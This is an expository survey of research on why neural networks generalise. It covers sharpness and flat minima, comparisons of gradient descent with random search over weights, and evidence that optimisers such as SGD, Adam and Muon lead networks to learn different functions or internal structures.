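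A more direct test is to search for flat minima deliberately. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, is designed to lower the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights. At each step it moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the gradient there, and then uses that gradient to update the original weights. SAM calculates two gradients per step, so training takes about twice as much computation.

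In the product model, the highest loss within a distance of 0.1 is about 0.01 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1), so SAM's objective favours (1, 1) even though both points have zero training error. Choosing (1, 1) would not improve performance on new data here. In practice, SAM has improved accuracy on a range of image tasks, but its benefits appear more limited in language models that see each training example only once.

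In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) compared SAM with AdamW on several small tasks. They estimated the size of the region around each solution where training loss stayed below a threshold, by moving away from the solution in 500 random directions and adjusting for the scale of the weights. SAM's solutions had larger regions but were only modestly more accurate. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 97.7% with AdamW to 97.8% with SAM when training on all 60,000 examples, and from 67.5% to 67.8% when training on only 60.

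These results fit the second claim, but SAM could also help for reasons other than flatness. Wen, Li and Ma examined this in 2023 with two-layer ReLU networks. For one architecture, they proved that the flattest solutions generalise. When they added bias terms, some of the flattest solutions only memorised the training data, and training for flatness could find them. With a form of layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, some of the flattest solutions also failed on new data, but SAM still found ones that generalised, so flatness alone could not explain its success there.

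Geiping and colleagues tested in 2022 whether good generalisation needs the noise of SGD. They trained a modern image network on CIFAR-10 using the full dataset at every step. Among other changes, they limited the size of the gradient and added an explicit penalty for large gradients. Accuracy exceeded 95%, about the same as with SGD, so random batches were not necessary for that level of accuracy. The result does not show whether the penalty helped by leading to flatter minima, by making training more stable, or in some other way.

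### Sharp minima that generalise better

In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues used measures of sharpness that adjust for the scale of the weights, and found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation across different training settings. They studied networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and pretrained image and language models that they fine-tuned. Sharpness was more closely related to settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalisation in some cases and hurt it in others. In several comparisons, the sharper networks did better on out-of-distribution data.

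The amount of training data can reverse the expected relationship between flatness and generalisation. Fan and colleagues trained some networks on 60 MNIST digits and others on the full 60,000, then measured the flatness of both using only the loss on the 60 digits, which both kinds of network fitted. The networks trained on all the data were in a smaller, sharper region of that loss but got nearly 98% of new digits right, while the networks trained on 60 generalised far worse.

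Fan and colleagues' explanation is that each extra example rules out some of the weights that fitted the earlier ones. With only 60 examples, a poor solution can leave many weights free to vary, so it looks flat. More examples raise the loss across most of that flat region, and a solution that was relatively sharp becomes one of the flattest that remain.

When the researchers added mislabelled examples instead of correct ones, the solutions were even sharper but generalised badly. On a fixed dataset, smaller batches and SAM both tended to produce flatter solutions with better accuracy. Flatness may therefore help compare solutions that similar optimisers find on the same data, without explaining why more data leads to better ones.

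Even that narrower claim has an exception. Fan and colleagues also trained networks on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, using about a third of the possible examples. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed but accuracy on unseen examples rose greatly, an effect known as grokking. Over the same period, the region of low loss around the weights shrank steadily. The later solution was therefore sharper but generalised much better, even though the dataset and optimiser stayed the same. Earlier studies found that such networks end up using a simple method based on the cyclic structure of the problem, so a sharp minimum can implement a simple algorithm.

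### Which directions matter

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, argue that the direction of flatness matters as well as the amount. Training a network many times on different samples of data gives final weights that vary more in some directions than in others. Their bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between the loss on new data and on training data, is lower when the weights vary most in directions where the loss curves least.

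The solutions to w1 + 2·w2 = 5 form a line. Moving the weights along this line doesn't change the loss, so it does no harm if each sample puts them at a different point on it, but moving them off the line raises the loss. Two training procedures could therefore generalise differently even with the same curvature, depending on which direction the choice of sample moves the weights.

For an image network trained on CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap shrank as batches got smaller. An earlier bound rose because it relied partly on the variance of the gradients during training. The bound from Peng and colleagues followed the gap and exceeded it by only a few per cent. This is good evidence that flatness can be part of an accurate description of generalisation, at least when batch size varies and the architecture and data stay the same. It does not establish that flatness causes the improvement.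 Computing the bound also requires information about the loss on unseen data and about how the weights vary between runs, which cannot be obtained from the sharpness of one finished network.

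## Do networks found without gradient descent generalise as well?

If the architecture and the data mostly decide which solution training finds, then guess and check, which draws random weights until they fit every training example, should find networks that generalise about as well as trained ones. This is hard to test because the number of draws needed grows quickly with the number of examples. Random answers to 16 two-class examples are all correct about once in 65,000 attempts, and random answers to 32 about once in 4 billion. Experiments with guess and check have therefore used very small training sets.

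### An apparent match between SGD and random search

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check on simple image tasks with versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network. They compared the resulting networks with SGD-trained ones that had similar training loss, adjusted for the size of the weights. Both kinds made similar numbers of mistakes on new images. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture and that the bias of SGD is secondary.

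Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which made the weights larger than usual. In a ReLU network without bias terms, scaling up a layer's weights doesn't change any classification, so guess and check works equally well with large or small weights, but SGD doesn't. If every weight in a five-layer network becomes five times larger, the outputs become 3,125 times larger. For a correctly classified example, a score z of 0.01 becomes about 31, where the logistic loss is almost flat. SGD therefore practically stops once it has classified every example correctly, even if some lie very close to the boundary.

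Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 LeNets with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart, using 16 training images. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to suit the size of each layer, SGD averaged 96.3%, while guess and check scored about the same as before. SGD also improved almost every network that guess and check had found. Better solutions therefore existed, but they took up too little of the weight space for guess and check to find them often.

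This comparison gave SGD 60 passes through the data, while guess and check stopped at the first network that fit the training data. Some of SGD's advantage probably comes from the extra training, which can widen the margin. But after a single pass, SGD's networks had adjusted losses similar to those of the guess-and-check networks, and were still more accurate at equal loss.

The way Chiang and colleagues adjusted the loss also made networks of different widths hard to compare. They divided each network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms. (The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) A matrix that copies its input unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 2 if there are four inputs and 10 if there are a hundred. With this adjustment, wider networks from guess and check looked better at equal loss. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by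 the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input, measured on the training and test images, wider networks looked worse.

Average accuracy rose with width under SGD but stayed about the same under guess and check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers lowered accuracy under guess and check, and either lowered it or made little difference under SGD, so they attribute the harm from depth to the architecture. They used at most 32 training images and do not claim that depth is harmful when there is plenty of data.

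### Estimating volume instead of guessing

Physicists have methods for estimating how common different states of a system are, even when some are too rare to find by random sampling. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied one of these methods to a small network that classified points arranged in spirals. Among weights with zero training error, those that took up the most volume had very high test accuracy. This accuracy rose as the network got deeper, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found for guess and check on images.

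Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the approach to four tasks. They estimated the entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight settings, for each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, high-entropy networks generally did better on new data than networks trained with SGD. In the published version (2026), the advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

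Gradient descent can also do worse than sampling when a network is slow to generalise. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares grokking to a liquid turning to glass when it cools too quickly. Gradient-based optimisers can get stuck in solutions that fit the training data but do not generalise, even though solutions that generalise occupy more volume.

### Counting networks by their accuracy

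Pakman and colleagues suggested that the size of the training set could explain why Peleg and Hein's results differed from those of Yang and colleagues. They tested this with 30, 300 and 600 training images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Each weight in their networks was either +1 or −1, so their base network, which had 75,958 weights, had 2^75,958 possible settings.

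They used the Wang–Landau method to estimate g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. It starts with equal estimates for all pairs of accuracies and repeats four steps:

1. Flip a few random weights, typically three to nine, and measure both accuracies of the new network.
2. Move to the new network with probability g(old pair)/g(new pair), or always if this ratio is above 1.
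3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
4. Once the search has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root.

If the current estimates are 1,000 for one pair and 10 for another, the search always accepts a move from the first to the second but accepts the reverse move only 1% of the time. Random flips lead to common pairs more often, so the estimates for those pairs grow until the acceptance rule cancels this difference. The estimates are then roughly proportional to the true numbers of networks. The search ends when f is within 0.001% of 1.

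To save time, Pakman and colleagues covered only networks with at most five training errors and a limited range of test accuracies. The longest search still took 645 hours. The number of networks with no training errors fell steeply on either side of the most common test accuracy, so one sampled at random would almost always score close to it.

The comparison networks had the same shapes but were trained with an Adam-based method for binary weights, using either all the data at every step or small random batches. On the base MNIST network, random sampling scored 28.5% with 30 examples, compared with 58.7% for full-batch gradient descent. With 600 examples, the scores were 75.0% and 88.5%. The table gives the advantage of full-batch gradient descent in percentage points. The deeper network has an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one has twice as many units in its hidden layer.

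| Dataset | Network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST | Wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 in every case, but it never closed. For the deeper MNIST network, it grew between 300 and 600 examples. With small batches, it grew over that range in three of the six cases. Accuracy often varied by several points between training runs, so some of these increases may be due to chance.

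The overall decline in gradient descent's advantage is partly because both methods have less room to improve as they approach 100% accuracy. On the base MNIST network, random sampling made 1.7 times as many mistakes as full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. Measured by this ratio, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent grew with more data for all three MNIST networks and shrank for all three Fashion-MNIST networks. Whether gradient descent matters less with more data therefore depends partly on how one measures its advantage.

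The networks that fit the data became more alike in test accuracy as the training set grew. With 30 examples, their accuracy varied widely, and gradient descent found unusually accurate ones. With 600, most had nearly the same, higher accuracy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture has more influence on the outcome as the amount of data increases.

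This does not fully reconcile the earlier experiments. Pakman and colleagues classify Yang and colleagues' experiments as having plentiful data. But even with 600 examples, random sampling never caught up with full-batch gradient descent, whereas Yang and colleagues found that high-entropy networks generally did better than SGD. Yang and colleagues also used networks with continuous weights and measured fit by training loss instead of training accuracy, and either difference could matter. Nobody has made such estimates for networks or datasets of the size developers use.

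### When theory favours random search

Theorems can cover networks too large for these searches. As described earlier, Alexander and colleagues proved that as a product of matrices gets wider, guess and check on it becomes no better than ignoring the training data. For normally distributed weights, the training data change the chance of a good solution by at most an amount proportional to 1/√k, where k is the width. The theorem covers linear layers and activations such as tanh, for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent starting from very small weights generalises in the two-layer linear case, so gradient descent is provably better than guess and check in that case.

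The theorem keeps the required closeness of fit to the data fixed as the width grows. It therefore doesn't rule out that, at any given width, guess and check could still lead to good solutions if the requirement were strict enough. Alexander and colleagues ruled this out only under stronger assumptions.

Depth has the opposite effect. With d linear layers and suitably normalised weights, the chance that guess and check fits the data but generalises badly is at most proportional to 1/d. A product of many random matrices tends to stretch one direction much more than the others. If each layer stretched that direction 1.5 times as much as any other, ten layers would stretch it about 58 times as much, and the product would be close to rank 1. This helps because the theorem assumes that the target matrix also has rank 1. For a target of higher rank, the same tendency could be a disadvantage.

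Alexander and colleagues tried to recover a 5 × 5 matrix of rank 1 from 15 measurements. With linear and tanh activations, gradient descent did well at every width they tried, while guess and check got worse as width increased. With more layers, guess and check approached the performance of gradient descent.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for random weights in ReLU networks. Buzaglo and colleagues had assumed that each weight could take only certain values, but this proof allows any value within a fixed range. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d closely matches the target. Random weights that fit n examples in a larger network, of width W and depth D, then have an error rate of at most roughly

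w·d·W·D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. If w is 5, d is 2, W is 100 and D is 3, this is 3,000/n, even though the larger network has more than 20,000 weights.

A similar guarantee holds when some training labels are wrong and the network has to fit those too. Madhow and Wang show this by adding a part to the small network that produces a narrow spike at each wrong label and leaves most other outputs unchanged. This does not conflict with the result of Alexander and colleagues, because for a fixed amount of data, the limit rises with the width W until it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

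### The volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose took trained networks and estimated the volume of nearby weights that produce almost the same behaviour. Along random directions, they searched for the distance at which the network's predictions changed by a set amount. In a network with N weights, a direction that extends a distance r contributes to the volume in proportion to r^N. With only 1,000 weights, a direction 1% longer than another contributes about 21,000 times as much. Random sampling nearly always misses the longest directions, so the simple estimate can be millions of orders of magnitude too low.

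To reduce this error, they used Adam's running average of squared gradients to identify flatter directions, sampled those directions more often, and corrected the estimate for the uneven sampling. The estimate is still more likely to be too low than too high, and its distance from the true volume is unknown.

One study applied the method to two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, one of which had also been trained to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the second generalised worse and had a smaller volume around it in parameter space. This agrees with the volume hypothesis but does not test how often training ends in each region, because both networks were trained by gradient descent.

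Scherlis and Belrose think the strong form of the hypothesis, which treats training as random sampling, is probably false. Suppose the starting weights have the same spread in two directions, along which the loss has curvatures of 1 and 10. After training with tiny steps for one unit of time, the spread is about 8,100 times as large in the flatter direction. Drawing weights from a wide starting distribution in proportion to e^(−loss) would make it only about 3.2 times as large. Noise from random batches does not correct this difference, because the noise is stronger in steep directions.

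Besides the weaker version about basins described earlier, they keep another, which compares two regions of low training loss, A and B:

P(A)/P(B) = (volume of A/volume of B) × (density in A/density in B).

Here, a region's volume is the probability that training starts in it, and its density is the probability that training ends in it divided by its volume. Scherlis and Belrose expect the ratio of two regions' volumes to matter more than the ratio of their densities, if the regions are suitably chosen. If region A has a million times the volume of region B but a hundredth of its density, training is still 10,000 times as likely to end in A.

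Peleg and Hein's experiment is evidence against this form for at least one choice of regions. Let A contain the networks that generalise as well as a typical SGD-trained one, and let B contain the other networks that fit the training data. Random sampling seldom finds a network in A, but SGD often does, so the density ratio outweighs the volume ratio.

### What equal accuracy can hide

Almost all these experiments measure performance on new examples, so they can't establish whether random search and training find the same algorithm. Networks that generalise equally well can also differ in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks trained with AdamW to high-entropy networks found by sampling, after both had learned modular arithmetic. Once both had also memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks still got about 95% of the original test questions right, and the AdamW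 networks about 75%. The sampled networks' weight matrices also had a higher effective rank, a measure of how many directions carry substantial strength, both before and after the memorisation. Neither robustness nor effective rank identifies the algorithm, so the two kinds of network might still have used the same method for the arithmetic.

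## Do optimisers that fit the data equally well learn different algorithms?

The comparisons between training and random search mostly measured accuracy. Researchers comparing optimisers have also tested networks on inputs chosen to expose different methods, and have looked inside the networks. They have found many cases where different optimisers lead to different functions, and a few small cases where they probably lead to different algorithms. One likely reason is that networks trained with different optimisers learn the parts of a task in different orders.

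### Strong components first, or all at once

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by a matrix U and the result by a matrix V. If the inputs vary equally and independently in every direction, the network has to match a single matrix that links inputs to outputs. This matrix splits into components, each with a singular value s that gives its strength. Common patterns tend to be stronger components than rare ones.

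Starting from tiny weights, gradient descent learns the components one at a time, strongest first. If σ is the strength learned so far, very small steps give

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

The factor σ appears because U scales the gradient for V, V scales the gradient for U, and both start near zero. Each component therefore grows slowly, then quickly, and levels off at s. This takes time roughly proportional to 1/s.

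Spectral descent is a simplified Muon with exact steps and no momentum. It discards the strengths of the gradient's components, so every unfinished component grows at the same rate. After time t, each of the two matrices has strength t along a component, so their product has strength t². The component is complete when t² reaches its target strength s, at time √s.

The table compares two components with strengths of 4 and 1. For gradient descent, both start at 0.001, and each counts as learned once it reaches 99% of its final strength.

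| Method | Time to learn s = 4 | Time to learn s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Spectral descent | 2 | 1 |

The two optimisers learn the components in opposite orders. Gradient descent has learned only about 2% of the weak component by the time it has learned the strong one, whereas spectral descent finishes the weak component when the strong one is still at a quarter of its final strength. The learning rate sets the unit of time in each row, so only the order can be compared between rows.

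Dragutinović and colleagues use these results to explain both Muon's speed and a possible drawback. Gradient descent raises the rank of the product VU one step at a time, with long plateaus in between, so it passes through simple solutions on the way to complex ones. Spectral descent avoids the plateaus but also skips the simple solutions.

In this linear problem, both methods end with strengths of 4 and 1 and therefore compute the same function. The order of learning can affect the final function only if training stops early or several solutions fit the data. The proofs assume infinitesimal steps and starting weights that line up with the components. With ordinary steps, spectral descent keeps overshooting components it has already learned, because it turns even a tiny remaining gradient into a full-sized step.

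Dragutinović and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified attention layer. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a sequence. Gradient descent trains the heads one at a time, while spectral descent trains them all together. Suppose two heads start equally small and handle input directions with variances of 8 and 1. With long sequences, gradient descent takes about 64 times as long to learn the second head as the first, while spectral descent takes only twice as long. Both optimisers learn the heads in the same order.

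### The shape of a digit or a single pixel

To test these ideas on an ordinary network, Dragutinović and colleagues added a second clue to the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each training image had one bright pixel at a position reserved for its digit, so a network could use either the shape or the pixel. They then tested which clue the networks relied on by using images where the two conflicted, such as a 3 with the pixel for a 2. A network relying on the pixel would answer 2.

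Networks trained with SGD relied almost entirely on the shape for much of training, and at the end they still followed the shape more often than the pixel. Networks trained with Muon began to use the pixel earlier and ended up following it more often. The balance under SGD stayed stable when the researchers extended training from 10 to 100 passes through the data.

The two networks therefore compute different functions, but this is only weak evidence that they use different algorithms. A simple classifier that read the last hidden layer could recover both clues perfectly from either network. Both networks may detect the same two features and combine them with different weights, like the two weighted-sum models at the start. The linear theory predicts the order of learning but does not fully explain the result, because in the linear case both optimisers end with the same strengths.

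The pixel is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but not elsewhere. SGD did better than Muon on images without the pixel when the training pixel had been faint, and Muon did better when it had been bright. This is because SGD concentrates on the stronger feature, which is the shape when the pixel is faint and the pixel itself when it is bright. Muon learns both features together, which helps when the pixel is bright. The pattern was similar when only 95% or 90% of the training images contained the pixel.

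This may explain why *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that Adam generalised better than SGD on datasets with spurious features. Simplicity bias would hurt SGD there if the spurious feature was also the dominant one. In the experiment with added pixels, however, Adam could do worse than SGD.

Vasudeva and colleagues also analysed small ReLU networks trained to separate two classes of points arranged in clusters. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary between the classes, while Adam learned a curved one that was closer to the best possible. These boundaries differ in kind, so the networks differed in more than how they weighted the same two clues. The results on spurious features, by contrast, are differences in test accuracy, which do not show what the networks compute.

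### One rule or many separate ones

A network can sometimes fit its training data either by learning one general rule or by handling each case separately. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a "routing" task that has seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source represents the numbers 1 to 4 by its own set of vectors, much as each language has its own words for them. The right output for a number is the same whatever its source and destination. The network has a separate input layer for each source, an output layer for each destination, and one shared layer between them.

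The training data covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination. SGD and spectral descent both fitted these perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right outputs for the 35 unseen combinations, but the spectral network did badly on them. The shared layer had a rank of about 4 in the SGD network, just enough to carry four different numbers, and a much higher effective rank in the spectral network.

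A pathway that serves many combinations gets a larger gradient than one that serves a single combination, so the shared pathway grows faster under gradient descent and can fit the data before separate pathways develop. Spectral descent removes this advantage because it ignores the size of the gradient.

This is better evidence of different algorithms than the pixel experiment, because the behaviour and the internal structure support the same conclusion. The SGD network seems to translate every source into a common form, while the spectral network seems to store the combinations separately. But every layer is linear, and the experiment used spectral descent instead of the full Muon optimiser.

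In a third task, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer with full Muon. The numbers 1 to 8 form a circle, and each sequence moves around it by a fixed skip. Starting from 1, a skip of 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1 and so on, while a skip of −2 gives 1, 7, 5, 3, 1. The transformer learned to predict the next number in sequences with skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the researchers then tested it on a skip of −2.

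One rule that works for every skip is to double the latest number, subtract the one before it and wrap around the circle. After 7 and 5, this gives 2 × 5 − 7 = 3. A transformer could instead learn a separate set of transitions for each skip it saw in training, which would not help with a skip of −2.

The transformer trained with SGD predicted sequences with a skip of −2 almost as well as those with a skip of 2. The one trained with Muon learned all the training skips but did poorly on −2. The SGD-trained network had weights that were close to low rank and relied more on one head, whereas the Muon-trained network used its heads more equally. This fits the idea that the first network learned a shared rule and the second learned the skips more separately. Dragutinović and colleagues did not trace how either network computes the next number, so the evidence about the algorithms is indirect.

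They found the same difference when they held out −1 instead of −2, and when they used three or four heads per layer. However, SGD lost its advantage after several other changes:

- replacing squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models
- adding layer normalisation
- adding feed-forward layers after the attention layers
- reducing the rank of each head from 12 to 8 or 4.

Adam and AdamW failed to extend to −2 even in the original setup. Most language models use cross-entropy, normalisation and feed-forward layers, so this experiment is only weak evidence of what SGD would learn in one of them.

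The researchers also tried to restore the missing behaviour. Introducing the skips gradually did not help Muon, and neither did stronger weight decay. With AdamW, they trained only some of the weights at first, then unfroze the rest one head at a time. The network then did better on −2, although its success varied greatly with the learning rate. This supports the idea that learning all the heads together causes at least part of the problem.

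All these experiments ran in minutes on a single graphics processor. Dragutinović and colleagues say their work does not show how Muon behaves at larger scale. Comparing Muon directly with SGD would be difficult there, because SGD is often unstable when training large models.

### Rare facts and more robust features

Learning weak components early can be useful when they are real but rare patterns. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this by treating parts of a transformer as a memory for facts. Such a memory might be a matrix that turns a vector for "the United Nations headquarters is located in" into a vector for "New York City". If the vectors for different facts are at right angles to each other, the matrix is a sum of components, one for each fact.

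Common facts produce larger gradients than rare ones, but Muon gives their components equally large updates. In a test where some facts appeared much more often than others, Muon and Adam both learned the common facts well, but Muon learned the rare ones better.

Wang and colleagues also trained a language model with 160 million weights, using Muon for some parts and Adam for the rest. Muon helped most in the feed-forward layers and in the attention matrices that carry information between tokens. It helped much less in the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes. Earlier research had found that the parts where Muon helped most store facts, so Wang and colleagues explained Muon's advantage in terms of memory.

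| Parts trained with Muon | Loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Query and key matrices | 3.89 |
| Feed-forward layers and the other attention matrices | 3.59 |
| All of these | 3.57 |

Using Muon only for the parts that store facts gave about 94% of the full improvement. This is evidence about where Muon helps, but the models did not fit the text equally well, because those trained with Muon learned more in the same number of steps. The result therefore does not show that Muon and Adam would lead models to learn different algorithms if both were trained to the same loss.

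The same limitation applies to much of the evidence in Ruan, Zhang and colleagues' *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026). They trained image and language models with the same amount of data for each optimiser, then tested them on damaged inputs, such as blurred photographs and text with spelling mistakes. Muon had the best average score for every model. They also kept the trained image networks fixed and fitted a new final layer for tasks such as recognising flowers or cars. Muon's networks did at least as well as the others in all eight comparisons.

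When trained on the same images, whether Adam or SGD learned features that transferred better depended on the architecture. SGD's features transferred better in a convolutional network, while Adam's did in a vision transformer.

Ruan and colleagues proved that, for single-layer classifiers compared at equal loss, a simplified Muon gives a larger average gap between the score of the right class and the highest score of any wrong class than a simplified Adam does. Its gap is also larger than gradient descent's unless the loss is extremely small. The three classifiers therefore compute different functions at the same loss, although each uses a single linear map.

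### What a higher rank means

Ruan and colleagues found that networks trained with Muon spread their activity over more directions. In the vision transformer, the average effective rank was 6.9 with Muon, 3.4 with SGD and 1.9 with Adam. They interpreted a higher rank as a sign of richer features, whereas Dragutinović and colleagues interpreted it as a sign of memorisation in the routing task.

These interpretations can both be right. Ruan and colleagues measured the network's activity on many inputs, while Dragutinović and colleagues measured a weight matrix. The tasks also differ, since four directions are enough to carry four numbers, but recognising a thousand kinds of object may benefit from many more. Rank alone therefore can't show whether a network has learned a general rule.

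Lower rank was an advantage in an experiment by Pascanu and colleagues, who trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different fixed order. Networks trained with Shampoo ended with higher average accuracy across the three versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW. Their internal activity also had a lower effective rank, even when training started from the same weights. Pascanu and colleagues tuned each optimiser's settings separately and used test error to decide when to stop training on each version, so they attribute the advantage to less forgetting.

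Pascanu and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary gradients treat each weight separately. Suppose a model outputs w1 + w2, both weights are zero and the right answer is 1. If each weight moves far enough to correct the whole error, both become 1 and the output overshoots to 2. An optimiser that accounts for the interaction can move each weight to 0.5. They think repeated overshooting spreads information over more directions than necessary, so later tasks are more likely to disturb it. In a separate test, a network that learned pairs of digits in turn forgot more when trained with Adam than with Shampoo, even when Adam's learning rate was lower.

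Lower rank in the network's internal activity and less forgetting after further training don't establish that it recognised digits by a different method. Shampoo also trained the network on the later tasks, so some of its advantage could come from how it changes a network, regardless of the solution already learned.

### Fine-tuning with the original optimiser

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) separated these two effects in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* by changing the optimiser between training and fine-tuning. They trained one copy of GPT-2, a small language model, with AdamW and another with Muon. They then fine-tuned each copy on mathematics, instructions or code, using several optimisers and learning rates. For a given level of performance on the new task, each copy forgot least when it was fine-tuned with the same optimiser it was first trained with.

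The result partly extended to Llama-2-7B, a larger model that its developers had trained with AdamW. Fine-tuning all its weights on mathematics with AdamW balanced learning and forgetting better than doing so with Muon. Full fine-tuning with AdamW also did better than LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. The reverse test would have needed a comparable model trained with Muon, and none was available.

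Liu and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If pretraining ends near a minimum, moving the weights a given distance raises the original loss more in steep directions than in flat ones, and so causes more forgetting. Different optimisers leave different directions steep. They propose that fine-tuning with the original optimiser moves the weights in ways that raise the original loss less.

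The weight matrices in the two copies of GPT-2 also differed in stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Stable rank averaged 66 with AdamW and 115 with Muon. The signals entering each layer were sparser with AdamW, meaning that fewer of their values were large.

The copies had similar losses on general text, 3.01 with AdamW and 2.97 with Muon, so the differences don't come mainly from one model having learned much more. The optimiser clearly has lasting effects on the trained weights. But weights can differ in steepness and still compute the same function, as the earlier rescaling examples showed, so this is not yet evidence that the models learned different algorithms.

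Liu and colleagues also found that Muon's early advantage did not always last. When the same optimiser was used for both stages, Muon could do no better than AdamW after fine-tuning on mathematics. Based on an experiment with artificial text, they suggest that models trained with Muon tend to memorise examples rather than learn their pattern, which would hurt most when there are few examples. This agrees with the results on the routing and cycle tasks, but memorisation of artificial text may not explain the results on mathematics.

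Ruan and colleagues used Adam to fine-tune language models that had first been trained with either Muon or Adam. The Muon-trained models still did better on the new tasks. The two studies are compatible, because Ruan and colleagues measured performance on the new tasks, not forgetting. Training with Muon may provide a better starting point even when fine-tuning with Adam makes the model forget more than necessary.

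### Equal errors, different forecasts

Two models can have the same average error but make different predictions. If the right answer is 4, forecasts of 3 and 5 are equally wrong but differ by 2. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, looked for such differences in forecasts of volatility, the size of a share price's movements. They trained four kinds of network with SGD, Adam and Muon to forecast the next day's volatility for companies in the S&P 500 index.

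Most of the combinations had very similar errors on 564,795 held-out observations. The researchers then trained networks from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, so that only the optimiser and its settings differed. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the two optimisers' forecasts differed from each other 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as forecasts from repeated runs of either optimiser with different random seeds. The exception was the comparison of Adam and Muon on the transformer, where the two differences were about equal.

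The forecasts of models trained with different optimisers differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. This is strong evidence that optimisers can lead to different functions even when test scores are nearly the same. Each optimiser had its own tuned learning rate and weight decay, so the update rule may not account for all of the difference.

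Cortesi and colleagues also estimated how much each past day contributed to the forecasts. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, relied more on recent days when trained with Adam and more on earlier days when trained with Muon. The networks may therefore weight the same history differently without using a different kind of algorithm. Simple linear models did about as well as the networks, and the best average score came from a linear model that used volatility over several periods.

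The differences could still have practical effects. The researchers built portfolios by ranking shares on forecast volatility. Two of the networks with the simplest architecture produced portfolios with nearly equal risk-adjusted returns before trading costs. One required replacing 16.3% of the portfolio each day and the other 10.5%, so the first would cost more to run. The comparison covered 2000 to 2024, including years the networks had trained on, so it shows how the forecasts affect trading but not how much money either portfolio would make.

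### One image, two internal designs

The clearest example of networks that compute the same function with different internal structures comes from networks that each draw a single image. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred images by choosing ones they liked. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Repeating this for every pixel produces the whole image, which therefore shows the network's output for every input it will receive.

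Kumar and colleagues studied a network that draws a skull. It was evolved by a process that changed both its weights and its structure without using gradients. They rewrote it as an ordinary layered network without changing its computation, then used SGD to train networks to draw the same image. Because each hidden unit's activity also forms an image, they could compare how the networks built up the skull.

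The evolved network's representation was close to what Kumar and colleagues call a "unified factored representation". The network tended to compute each regularity once and reuse it, while keeping unrelated features separate. The networks trained with SGD had a "fractured entangled representation", in which several units separately handled parts of the same regularity and also affected unrelated features.

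For example, a network could draw a symmetrical face by calculating each pixel's distance from the vertical centre line, then using the same steps to draw both eyes. Another network could produce exactly the same face by drawing each eye separately. Changing a weight that controls eye size would alter both eyes in the first network but only one in the second. When Kumar and colleagues varied individual weights, the evolved networks were much better at changing a meaningful feature while preserving the rest of the image.

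*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same distinction more generally. Two representations can be equivalent on all observed data but respond differently to an intervention. The skull example has no new pixels to test, so the comparison is good evidence of different algorithms for the same function, but it can't show that either network would generalise better.

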